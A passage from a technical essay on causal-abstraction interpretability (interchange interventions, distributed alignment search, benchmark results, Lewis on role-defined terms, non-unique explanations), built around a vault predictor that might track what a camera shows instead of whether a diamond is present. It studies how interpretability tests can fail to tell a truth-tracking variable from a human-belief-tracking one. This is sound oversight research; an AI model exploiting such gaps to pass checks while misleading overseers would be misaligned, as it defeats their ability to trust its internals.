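| (0, 0) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | **0 / 1** |
| (0, 1) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | **1 / 0** | 1 / 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | **0 / 1** |
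| (1, 1) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | **1 / 0** | 1 / 1 |

*h*₃ passes 12 times out of 16. The four failures, in bold, are the cases where the source has a theft and its tampering differs from the base's. If the source has no theft, the diamond is there and the camera shows it, whatever the tampering. After a theft, the picture depends on tampering. The human model takes the tampering from the base, but *h*₃ also carries over the source's tampering.

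If none of the test inputs has tampering, only four pairs remain, and both candidates pass every time because the two units always have equal values and the forecast is the same for both. A perfect score on those runs doesn't show which unit tracks the diamond. The swap test can distinguish two candidates only on inputs where their values differ.

Such inputs need not include a concealed theft. The three kinds of run that people can label correctly form nine pairs, and *h*₃ fails on the one whose base has tampering and no theft and whose source has an open theft. The failure would be easy to miss in a random sample, though. If theft and tampering each happen independently in one run out of ten, a failing pair occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018, so *h*₃ scores about 98%.

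A unit that plays no part in the forecast can still score well. Let *h*₄ = 1 − *t* be such a unit, of the kind described earlier, from which a probe could read the diamond perfectly. Swapping it never changes the forecast, but it passes in 12 of the 16 pairs because the human model also predicts no change in those pairs. *h*₃ gets the same score for a quite different reason.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which ran interchange interventions alongside probes, concentrated on pairs for which the swap changes the output. In the vault, the human model predicts a change in only four pairs. *h*₄ fails all four and *h*₃ passes three. But keeping only these pairs removes three of the four that *h*₃ fails. In those three, the output should stay the same, but swapping *h*₃ changes it. A good set therefore includes both pairs where the output should change and pairs where it should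 not.

### Distributed alignment search

The vault predictor has three units, so an experimenter can try each one. A real network has far too many possible groups of units to test them all. Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing every group of 32 units out of the 768 at one position in a single layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, would take about 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds. Even testing every group would miss the two bits in the earlier example, because a rotation had mixed them across both hidden units.

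The experimenter could undo that rotation because she knew its angle. Distributed alignment search learns the rotation from examples. The experimenter first chooses a place in the network, such as one layer at one word of the input, whose state is a vector **h** of *d* numbers. She also chooses how many dimensions, *m*, to give the high-level variable. The alignment map is a *d*-by-*d* rotation matrix *R*, which starts out random.

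For each base and source, the search rotates both vectors, takes the first *m* numbers from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back:

**h**(new) = *R*⁻¹ [ *M* ∘ *R* **h**(source) + (1 − *M*) ∘ *R* **h**(base) ],

where *M* is a list of *m* ones followed by *d* − *m* zeros, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The network then finishes its computation from the new vector. In the original units, the *m* dimensions form a subspace, a set of directions that may each involve every unit in the layer. If there are two high-level variables, each gets its own subspace, and the two do not overlap.

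For each pair, the experimenter makes the swap in the human model and uses its answer as the training label. The loss is the cross-entropy, which for one pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to this label. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Gradient descent adjusts *R* in many small steps to reduce the total loss. The network's weights and the human model stay fixed, so the search only changes how the experimenter reads the network.

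Finally, she measures the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs not used in training, because *R* can have millions of entries, enough to fit chance patterns in the training pairs. She usually repeats the procedure for several layers, positions, subspace sizes and random starting points. Each repetition is another chance to get a high score by luck, so she also needs separate data to choose among the runs.

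A rotation can find a variable only if the network encodes it in a linear subspace. Geiger and colleagues note that an invertible non-linear map could replace the rotation. More powerful maps make a match easier to find but less informative, as a later section explains.

### First results on small networks

Geiger and colleagues tried the search on the sameness network's task, which psychologists call hierarchical equality. They trained a larger network than the one worked through by hand and represented each object as a random vector. The network answered every test question correctly, including questions about vectors that were not in its training data.

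They compared three high-level models that all solve the task:

- one computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two judgments;
- one computes only whether the left pair matches and leaves the rest to the last step;
- one stores only the identity of the first object.

With the first model, the search reached 100% accuracy in the first hidden layer, while the best groups of single units found by direct trial reached 60%. The second model scored up to 99%, and the third never rose above 55%, where guessing gives 50%. In the second hidden layer, the first model scored at most 67%, and in the third layer it was close to chance.

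Those scores are for the pairs used to train the search, and each is the best of three attempts. For the 100% score, the search used eight dimensions for each judgment in a layer of 16 units, which takes up the whole layer. With two dimensions for each, the score was 97%.

If the subspace for the left judgment merely stored the objects, a second search within it should find the first object's identity. That search scored about 50%, so the network seems to store the judgment itself.

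The same check gave a different result on BERT. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, as "a man is in a taxi" implies "a man is in a car". The proposed high-level model had one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentence contains a negation. The search found a match for this model with 100% accuracy. But a second search, inside the subspace for the relation between the words, recovered the individual words with up to 98% accuracy. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the subspace was a "data structure" holding the two words and did not encode the relation between them.

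The subspace passed because swapping it carries over both words, and later layers can work out their relation from them. The same problem could arise with the diamond. A subspace that held the thief's position and the state of the locks could pass as the diamond variable if later layers worked out from these whether the diamond was gone, even though no number in the subspace represented whether the diamond was there.

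Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights, which perform the equality task at chance. The interchange score stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take the results as a sign that the search cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. The rise at large sizes is less reassuring, because a wide layer gave the search enough accidental structure to steer an untrained network's answers.

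### The price task in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of the LLaMA language model trained to follow instructions. This was an early test of causal abstraction on a general-purpose language model, though Alpaca is small and old by current standards.

Alpaca's instruction was to say yes only if an amount fell between two prices, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. The vector at each word position had 4,096 numbers, so the rotation matrix had 16.8 million entries.

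Trying every subspace size at this scale would have been too slow, so Wu and colleagues had the search learn the size. They let the entries of *M* take values between 0 and 1, with a movable boundary between the part from the source and the part from the base. They gradually sharpened the boundary during training and rounded every entry to 0 or 1 for the final score. Where the search succeeded, each variable occupied about 5% to 10% of the dimensions.

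"Interpretability at Scale: Identifying Causal Mechanisms in Alpaca" proposes four ways Alpaca might do the task and reports a search for each in seven layers and at a range of word positions.

| Proposed variable or variables | Best accuracy | Approximate accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower price? | 90% | 50% |
| Is it above the lower price, and is it below the upper price? | 86% | 50% |
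| The midpoint between the prices | 70% | 60% |
| The pair of prices, as one unit | 72% | 60% |

The last column is needed to interpret the others, because a score of 70% is only about ten points better than that of an untrained rotation. The first two proposals did much better, and they are consistent with each other, since the first tracks one of the two checks in the second. Their high scores clustered at a few places in the network, whereas the other two proposals had middling scores everywhere.

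Wu and colleagues tested whether the match held beyond the training inputs. They trained the search with prices of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, then scored it, without further training, with prices of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. Accuracy was 94% on the first pair and 95% on the second. It was still 83% when they put irrelevant text before the question, and also 83% when they changed the answers from yes and no to true and false. On a LLaMA network with random weights, the search reached 69% at best, about what always giving the most common answer would score, and this fell to 0% under the same changes.

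Wu and colleagues say that a perfect score would identify a correct causal structure in the model, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

Later studies added other controls. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), on how language models process certain sentence structures, trains a second search on the same sentence pairs with the labels flipped. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) compares each result with a random subspace of the same size at the same place in the network.

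### What shared benchmarks found

Early papers chose their own tasks and input pairs, so their scores were hard to compare. *RAVEL* (2024) gave researchers a common test of how well a method separates the attributes of one entity, such as a city's country and language, inside the model Llama 2. A version of distributed alignment search that trains on several objectives at once did best.

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is broader. It fixes the tasks, models and input pairs, and keeps one test set private. It also excludes any pair that includes an input the model gets wrong, since there is no correct behaviour to explain. The largest of its four models is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

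A multiple-choice task shows how researchers choose pairs. The human model has one variable for the position of the right choice and another for the output letter. On most pairs, swapping either variable would give the same result. Suppose instead that the base has choices A to D, with the fourth correct, and the source has choices W to Z, with the second correct. Swapping in the source's position should produce B, the second letter in the base, while swapping in the source's letter should produce X. Letting the tampering differ between source and base serves the same purpose.

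The table gives the share of swaps that pass in the best layer of Llama 3.1. The middle column is for a method that learns which individual units to swap, and the last column is for swapping the whole vector.

| Variable | Distributed alignment search | Selected units | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the right choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position of the right choice | 91% | 73% | 68% |
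| City's continent | 83% | 80% | 62% |
| City's language | 70% | 64% | 57% |
| City's country | 64% | 59% | 53% |
| Carried 1 in two-digit addition | 65% | 58% | 45% |

The search usually does best. Mueller and colleagues expected this because it is the only method that builds its features from the human model's answers, and they treat it as a standard for the methods that don't. Sparse autoencoders re-code activations into a long list of candidate concepts without using a human model, and their features did no better than ordinary units.

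Averaged over all layers, the search's scores are lower, at 77% for the position of the right choice and 58% for the country. Some of the weakness of the whole-vector swap comes from the design of the tests. In half of the prompts about cities, the question is about an attribute other than the one the swap targets, so the answer should not change, but replacing the whole vector changes it anyway.

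The last row shows the poorest result. In 17 + 25 the ones digits add up to 12, so a 1 carries into the tens and the answer is 42. Swapping in the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer to 32. Llama 3.1 gave the predicted answer 65% of the time in its best layer. Gemma 2, a smaller model, did so 35% of the time, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level. The carry is the same in both runs for about half of their random pairs, so a swap with no effect would still pass on those.

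These models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports a spurious match for this variable.

A public competition on the same benchmark followed. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one team's two extensions of distributed alignment search, both of which add non-linear steps. On Llama 3.1, the simpler extension raised the best score for a city's country from 64% to 79%, and for its language from 70% to 79%. The score for the carry stayed at 65%. Arad and colleagues want more controls before anyone accepts the gains, because a flexible enough method can learn a variable that the network doesn't have.

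Failures on arithmetic continued in newer work. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched for the carry in four-digit addition in two differently trained versions of a language model. It used pairs of problems for which the swap should change exactly one digit of the answer, and counted a pass only if the model gave the exact predicted number. The two versions scored 1.6% and 12.5% on held-out problems. They scored only 3.1% and 9.4% on the problems used to choose among the runs, so the search had not found a good match even there.

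These numbers aren't comparable with those in the table because many of the table's pairs require no change. They also don't show whether the model adds without a carry or stores the carry where a rotation cannot isolate it.

### The hypothesis comes first

Distributed alignment search looks for a variable that someone has already described. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network. The algorithm may come from psychology, as with the equality task, or from another analysis of the same model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), for example, fitted a simpler stand-in model to suggest which cues language models use and then ran the search to test whether those cues affect the answers. Other researchers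 have used such searches to look for variables that track belief and truth.

The search cannot find the right algorithm if nobody has written it down. Wu and colleagues list this among the reasons a failed search is weak evidence. Mueller and colleagues add that a language model's concepts for a task may not relate to the ones people use.

The owner of the vault is better placed in this respect, because she already knows which concept she wants. But her causal model also has to supply the label for every training pair, so she needs runs in which she knows whether there was a theft and whether there was tampering.

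If none of those runs has tampering, the search reaches 100% both in the layer that holds *h*₁ and in the layer that holds *h*₃. She can add pairs for every kind of tampering she understands, but not for a kind that nobody has thought of. So a part of the predictor that tracks the belief of an observer who checks for every known kind of tampering could pass every test she can set.

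## Whether only one variable can fill the role

The argument for finding the diamond by its causal role ends with the premise that only one part of the predictor passes the tests. "The variable that plays the causal role of the diamond" is a definite description, which picks something out only if exactly one thing fits it. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, the philosopher David Lewis (1972) noted that "the moon of Venus" picks out nothing because Venus has no moon, and "the moon of Mars" picks out nothing because Mars has two.

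### Lewis on terms defined by their roles

Lewis imagines a detective explaining a murder to the people in a country house. He tells them that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and Z took a lead pipe from X in the billiard room. The detective never says who X, Y and Z are, so his listeners know only what they learn from the story. Suppose the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people. Then X must be Plum, Y must be Peacock and Z must be Mustard, because the detective used each letter for whoever played that part in the story.

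Lewis's method works for any theory that introduces new terms. He writes the theory as one long sentence and replaces each new term with a blank, keeping the words that people already understood. A realization of the theory is any set of things that makes the sentence true when its members fill the blanks. If there is exactly one realization, the new terms name its members. In symbols, *t* = the *x* such that *T*[*x*], where *T*[*x*] is the sentence with its blanks. Lewis wanted to apply this method to the mind. On his account, pain is whatever state has the causes and effects that pain has according to common sense. If physiologists find that a certain neural state has them, pain is that neural state.

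In the vault example, the human causal model corresponds to the detective's story. People already understand theft, tampering and the camera image. The diamond is the blank, to be filled by whatever plays its causal role.

Lewis holds that if a theory has more than one realization, its terms name nothing. His earlier paper, *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), adapts a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose version lets the terms name the members of some realization without settling which one. Lewis objects that only an arbitrary choice could settle it. He claims only that scientists can reasonably hope a good theory has one realization, not that it could never have several.

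He also points out that adding claims to a theory reduces the risk that several things fit it but increases the risk that nothing does. The owner of the vault faces the same trade-off. If her model also described how the diamond affects a scale and a light beam, fewer parts of the predictor would fit it by accident. But if the predictor ignored the light beam, no part would fit.

Lewis is more lenient about small mistakes. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 and the true time was 11:37, the story as told is true of nobody. Lewis still lets the names refer to the people who fit it most closely, provided they fit closely enough. If there is a tie, the names refer to nobody.

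A tie of this kind is easy to produce in the vault. Two units of the original predictor, *h*₃ (the camera image) and *h*₄ (an idle unit that tracks the diamond), each passed 12 of the 16 swaps. If a predictor computed *h*₃ directly from its inputs, without *h*₁, these two units would be the nearest candidates. They differ after a concealed theft, when *h*₃ is 1 and *h*₄ is 0.

### Harmless and harmful ties

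Lewis's standard is stricter than the owner needs. Suppose the predictor copies *h*₁ into a later layer and computes the forecast from the copy. Two parts fit the role, so by Lewis's rule "the diamond variable" names nothing, but the owner always gets the same answer from either one. She only needs every part that passes her tests to group the situations the same way. A tie is harmful if two parts pass but put a concealed theft into different groups.

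A small change to the vault predictor produces a harmful tie. As before, *h*₁ = 1 − *t*, *h*₂ = *k*, and *h*₃ is 1 if *h*₁ or *h*₂ is 1. Now let the forecast be 1 if *h*₃ or *h*₂ is 1, so the predictor uses the tampering value twice. The forecasts stay the same because *h*₃ is already 1 whenever *h*₂ is, but the swap results change. The table gives each unit's value in the four situations and the number of swaps it passes when treated as the diamond variable. The owner can label the nine of the 16 pairs in which neither run is a concealed theft.

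| Unit | No theft, no tampering | Tampering only | Open theft | Concealed theft | Labelled pairs passed | All pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 of 9 | 16 of 16 |
| *h*₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 of 9 | 14 of 16 |

In the original predictor, *h*₃ failed one of the nine labelled pairs. It now passes all nine, because the forecast still takes the tampering value from the base run after the swap. It fails only when the swap copies a concealed theft into a run without tampering. The human model then predicts an empty pedestal, but the predictor forecasts a diamond. The owner cannot score those pairs unless she knows about the theft.

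Two parts that both pass can disagree in this way only because the tests leave out one kind of situation. If the tests covered all 16 pairs, copying either part into a run without tampering would have to produce an empty pedestal exactly when the source had a theft, so each part would have to distinguish theft from no theft in every situation.

### Re-coding inside a block

In earlier sections, re-coding a variable's values counted as harmless. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove exactly which re-codings are safe in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*. They start from a constructive abstraction, calling its groups of activations blocks and its high-level variables concepts. They then apply an invertible map to the whole state and translate the interventions to match.

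The theorem covers every constructive abstraction built on the given blocks. A map preserves all of these abstractions if it re-codes each block separately. It may also move the numbers to new positions, as long as the experimenter keeps track of where each block went. Every other map breaks at least one of the abstractions.

If the map re-codes each block separately, then setting a block to a fixed value in the old code means setting it to a fixed value in the new code, so the concept still depends on that block alone. For the converse, Zaghw and colleagues consider the abstraction whose concepts are the complete values of the blocks. Any map that mixes two blocks breaks this abstraction.

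Their two-variable example uses XOR, written ⊕, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be yes-or-no variables, each forming its own block and standing for its own concept, *Z*₁ or *Z*₂. The new code is

*Y*₁ = *X*₁ ⊕ *X*₂ and *Y*₂ = *X*₂.

The map loses no information, since *X*₁ = *Y*₁ ⊕ *Y*₂ and *X*₂ = *Y*₂. To translate the old intervention "set *X*₁ to 0", we undo the map, set *X*₁ to 0 and apply the map again, which takes (*Y*₁, *Y*₂) to (*Y*₂, *Y*₂). So in the new code, the intervention copies *Y*₂ into *Y*₁, and the result depends on the current state. The concepts also overlap now, because *Z*₁ depends on both new variables and *Z*₂ on one of them. The equation for exact transformation still holds with these translated interventions, but the abstraction is no longer constructive.

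Applying this map to the vault units *h*₁ and *h*₂ gives a first variable, *h*₁ ⊕ *h*₂, that is 1 in an undisturbed vault and after a concealed theft, and 0 after an open theft and after tampering without theft. Using this variable alone to tell whether the diamond is present would give the wrong answer in two of the four situations, although the two new variables together still determine *D*.

A map that mixes blocks may still leave a particular concept readable. In another example from Zaghw and colleagues, four yes-or-no variables form two blocks of two, and each concept is the XOR of its block. The map adds *X*₃, by XOR, to both members of the first block. The two additions cancel, so the first concept is still the XOR of the first two variables. They count this abstraction as preserved, but the example shows only that the concepts can still be read. Setting both members of the first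 block to 0 in the old variables becomes copying *Y*₃ into both in the new variables, which is the kind of state-dependent operation they ruled out in the two-variable example.

They also show that if two abstractions on the same blocks group the blocks' states in the same way, they differ only in how they label the concept's values. For the diamond, this condition is the owner's requirement that every candidate group the situations alike. The theorem assumes that someone has already found the blocks and an exact abstraction, so it doesn't help choose between *h*₁ and *h*₃, which are different blocks of the same predictor.

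Zaghw and colleagues tried moving interventions between separately trained networks. They trained one reference autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, and ten others on the same artificial data. They kept the four of those ten that reconstructed the data well enough. They then changed a concept in the reference network, translated the change block by block into the other four, and compared the results with the correct outputs. The error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstruction without any intervention. The test conditions were favorable because the networks' design matched the process that generated the data and the researchers had labels for the concepts.

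### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues checked for ties by brute force, training networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their first example network computes XOR and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units, and one output. An explanation is an algorithm built from logical steps such as AND and OR, plus a mapping from each step to the neurons that hold its result. Two explanations are incompatible if they use different algorithms or map the same algorithm to different neurons.

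Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and tried every group of neurons as the location of each intermediate step. They kept the mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, except those contained in a larger perfect mapping. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, 159 in total, so a perfect score did not identify a single algorithm or location.

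They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from the network. They removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 sub-networks, or circuits, that still computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to interpret each remaining neuron as a logical step whose value is consistent with the steps before it. They found 45,543 such interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. This larger number is weaker evidence against interchange interventions, because the interpretations only had to be consistent on ordinary inputs.

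One neuron in another of the XOR networks can be interpreted in two ways, depending on which activations count as 1. If activations above −0.003 count as 1, the neuron computes "the inputs are not both 1". If the cutoff is 0.321, it computes "neither input is 1". The neuron's activation must therefore be lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when exactly one is, and highest when neither is. The two interpretations differ only when exactly one input is 1, because that activation falls between the two cutoffs.

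A vault predictor could have a unit like this, equal to *h*₁ + *h*₃. It would be 2 when the diamond is safe, 1 after a concealed theft, and 0 after an open theft. In the runs that people can label, its value is always 2 or 0. A cutoff of 1.5 makes the unit a diamond variable, and a cutoff of 0.5 makes it a human-belief variable. Both cutoffs fit every label, so even an experimenter who had found the only relevant unit could misinterpret it.

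Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

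Exhaustive search is impossible in larger networks, but Méloux and colleagues searched part of one. They trained a network with up to 128 units per layer to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then searched its last few small layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since it seems unreasonable to reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more neuron. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if the goal is to predict and control the network's behaviour. If it does matter, researchers need stricter tests, such as ones that account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out. Uniqueness does matter to the owner of the vault, because in the modified predictor *h*₃ predicts and controls the forecast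 correctly on every labelled run but still gives the wrong answer after a concealed theft.

The count of 159 also includes ties that would not trouble her. Their interchange test covers every input to XOR, so it has no counterpart to a concealed theft. Two locations for the same step can both get perfect scores because one holds a copy of the other's information.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports different circuits with the same function in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), also on language models, reports alternative circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Both studies examine which components produce a behaviour, so they do not show whether two variables would give conflicting values for a fact such as the diamond's presence.

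*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models answering ordinary questions. Alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer, and less so when it was confident. If that holds for predictors too, ties would be most common in unfamiliar situations, where the owner most needs a single answer. The study also disabled the same neurons in two standard ways, by setting them to zero and by replacing their values with values from other inputs, and the two methods gave completely conflicting results.

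### What the available interventions can separate

The interventions available to an experimenter also affect which variables she can tell apart. *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) studies an experimenter who sees only the data a causal model generates, not its variables. Each pair of samples has one from before an intervention and one from after it, and she does not know which variables the intervention set. Earlier work showed that she can recover the whole model, up to re-coding, if each variable is sometimes the only target. Li and colleagues ask how much she can recover when interventions target only certain groups of variables.

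An intervention can change only the variables it sets and those downstream of them. The theorem guarantees that a researcher can recover a coarser model. This model merges two variables if every available intervention either leaves both unchanged or can change both.

In an example with five variables, interventions can set variable 3, variables 3 and 4 together, or variables 4 and 5 together. Setting 3, with or without 4, leaves 1, 2 and 5 unchanged. Setting 4 and 5 leaves only 1 and 2 unchanged, because 3 is downstream of 5. Variables 1 and 2 merge because no intervention changes them, and variables 3 and 4 merge because every intervention changes both. Variable 5 changes only when it is set together with 4, so it stays separate even though no intervention sets it alone. A further theorem recovers variable 3 by itself if it is a single number, but not its causal connections to the other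 variables.

The same rule applies to the vault. If the only interventions cause thefts, tampering is the only variable that stays fixed. Theft, the diamond, the camera image and the person's belief all merge into one variable, so nothing distinguishes a diamond variable from a human-belief variable. Interventions on tampering leave theft and the diamond unchanged but can affect the camera image and the belief. Adding these interventions splits the merged variable into two, one combining theft and the diamond and the other combining the camera image and the belief.

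The vault example only illustrates the theorem, because the theorem requires continuous variables and the vault's variables are yes-or-no. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and an experimenter who cannot look inside the system. Someone testing a neural network can look inside, but she still needs interventions that change the diamond and the belief separately.

### Narrowing the candidates

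Adding interventions can remove some ties. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes a proof for a network with two parallel pathways, A and B, where a circuit containing only one of them, whether A or B, reproduces the behaviour. The tie disappears once the tests include interventions on single components. If the network relied on A alone, disabling A would change the output. It does not, because B still works, so the explanation that mentions only A is wrong. The explanation that mentions only B is wrong for the same reason.

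An added intervention also separates *h*₁ from *h*₃ in the modified vault predictor. The experimenter takes a run with an open theft, sets the tampering unit *h*₂ to 1, and reads the values of both candidates. Tampering with a camera cannot bring back a diamond, so the diamond variable stays at 0 in the human model. *h*₁ also stays at 0, but *h*₃ changes to 1, which rules out *h*₃ without the need for a concealed theft. Interchange intervention accuracy does not detect this difference because it is calculated only from the forecasts.

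To run this test, she must already know which part of the predictor represents tampering. Lewis's method defines the terms of a theory together, so a mistake about one can spoil the test of another.

Additional outputs help in a similar way. Suppose the predictor also uses *h*₁ to forecast the reading of a scale under the pedestal. Copying *h*₃ from an open theft into an undisturbed run makes the camera forecast show an empty pedestal, but the scale forecast still includes the diamond's weight. The human model predicts that both forecasts change, so *h*₃ fails on a pair of runs that the owner can label. But if the tampering also fakes the scale's reading, the predictor could compute both forecasts from *h*₃ and *h*₂, and the tie would return.

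Méloux and colleagues found a limited effect of this kind. They trained networks with hidden layers of three units to compute between one and six logical functions at once. The number of explanations for each function fell as they increased the number of functions from one to four. Beyond four functions, the change was not statistically significant.

### Descriptions at different levels of detail

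Some explanations that seem to conflict are true descriptions at different levels of detail. Explanatory pluralists in the philosophy of science make this point about science in general, and Méloux and colleagues accept it. They tried to exclude such cases by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the method of simplifying the network.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The comparison has to fix a level of detail, because they find that defining equivalence without one gives absurd results.

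To test a method based on this idea, they wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and two look for duplicates. They built 100 networks from each program and compared the networks' internal activations using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Networks built from the same program had very similar activations. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs, and only 0.01 between sorting programs and programs that look for duplicates. The method can show that two networks probably work alike, but it does not locate a variable such as the diamond in either.

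In the vault example, a predictor might track the diamond's exact position, while the owner's model has only two values, "in the vault" and "not in the vault". Both descriptions can be correct, and they give the same answer to her question because the position determines whether the diamond is in the vault. Any other more detailed variable would also answer her question, as long as merging some of its values gives *D* and she knows which values to merge.

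The original vault predictor also fits a shorter model that leaves the diamond out. The shorter model's only variable between the inputs and the forecast is "the camera will show a diamond", which corresponds to *h*₃, and the model passes all 16 swaps. It describes the predictor accurately, but by Sun and Toneva's principle it is not equivalent to the owner's model. The predictor described earlier that computes only *t* × (1 − *k*) implements the shorter model and has no hidden unit for the diamond. The two models offer rival candidates for the same role only if someone takes the shorter model's variable as the answer to "is the diamond there?", and after a concealed theft that answer would be yes even though the diamond is gone.

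## If any alignment map is allowed, every network implements every algorithm

The tied candidates in the previous section were existing parts of a network, such as *h*₁ and *h*₃. Alignment maps add many more candidates, because each map re-codes the activations into a new set of variables. If an experimenter may use any invertible map, nearly every network contains a variable for nearly every role she can describe.

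### The stone that runs every program

Philosophers met this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. One early answer was that an object runs a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states so that the two change in step. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) objected that such a mapping is far too easy to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard, who review the debate, trace an earlier version of the objection to Ian Hinckfuss.

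Suppose a program passes through the states P, Q, Q, P over four minutes while a stone warms in the sun. The stone's temperature is different each minute, so we can let P stand for its temperatures in the first and last minutes and Q for its temperatures in the two between. The stone then goes through P, Q, Q, P just as the program does. We could match the stone to any other sequence of four states by grouping its temperatures differently.

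David Chalmers (1996) answered that an object implements a program only if it matches the program's causal structure. He treats a program's state as a list of components and requires the object to have a separate part for each. The parts must also affect one another as the program's rules require, even in situations that never arise. A stone has no parts that interact this way. The mapping also covers only the four temperatures that occurred, so it doesn't specify what the stone would do if it started in Q.

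Constructive abstraction meets both of Chalmers's demands. Each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and interventions test what would happen in situations that do not arise by themselves. But the groups need to be separate only after the re-coding, and if any re-coding is allowed, trivial matches become possible again.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this for neural networks under five assumptions.

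1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless. This holds for text and for digital images of a fixed size.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every answer stays within reach of every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network clearly prefer it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a unit of its own, in the right order of computation, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
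5. The network solves the task, meaning that it gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that for any network that meets these assumptions and any algorithm that solves the same task, some alignment map makes the network implement the algorithm. Under that map, swapping in a variable's value from another run always affects the output as the algorithm predicts, even if that other run already contained swaps. Interchange interventions are swaps of this kind, so the algorithm's interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

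The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, satisfies the second one with probability 1 when its weights are random. Two inputs could produce the same activations only if some weight took one exact value, which has zero probability when numbers have unlimited precision. The third assumption can fail because some language models have words in their vocabulary that they can never rank first, but earlier work found that this is rare in practice.

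The proof depends on there being more real numbers than items in any list, even an infinite one. The activations that can occur in a layer, over all inputs and all earlier swaps, form a list. The map can therefore re-code the layer so that each new number has a different value for every activation on the list. Any one of these numbers then identifies the whole state of the layer, and through it the input. An experimenter can assign one of these numbers to each variable in the algorithm and look up the variable's value from it.

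A swap combines a number that identifies the source with numbers that identify the base. No ordinary run produces such a mixture, so the map can still translate it into any activations that it has not already used. The proof chooses activations from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Enough unused ones always exist, because if some activations make the network give an answer by a clear margin, all activations close enough to them do so too, and there are more of these than there are mixtures.

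### One number read as the diamond and as the belief

The vault is small enough that we can do the construction by hand. We start with the predictor described earlier that has no diamond variable. Its hidden unit *u* = *t* × (1 − *k*) is 1 only for an open theft, and its forecast is 1 − *u*. We add another unit, *v* = *t* + 2*k*, which the forecast ignores, so that the layer keeps all the information about the input. We then re-code (*u*, *v*) as (*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* both equal *v* in the four runs that can occur.

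| Run | *u* | *v* | New code (*a*, *b*) | Diamond | Person's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, no tampering | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Open theft | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering only | 0 | 2 | (2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Concealed theft | 0 | 3 | (3, 3) | 0 | 1 |

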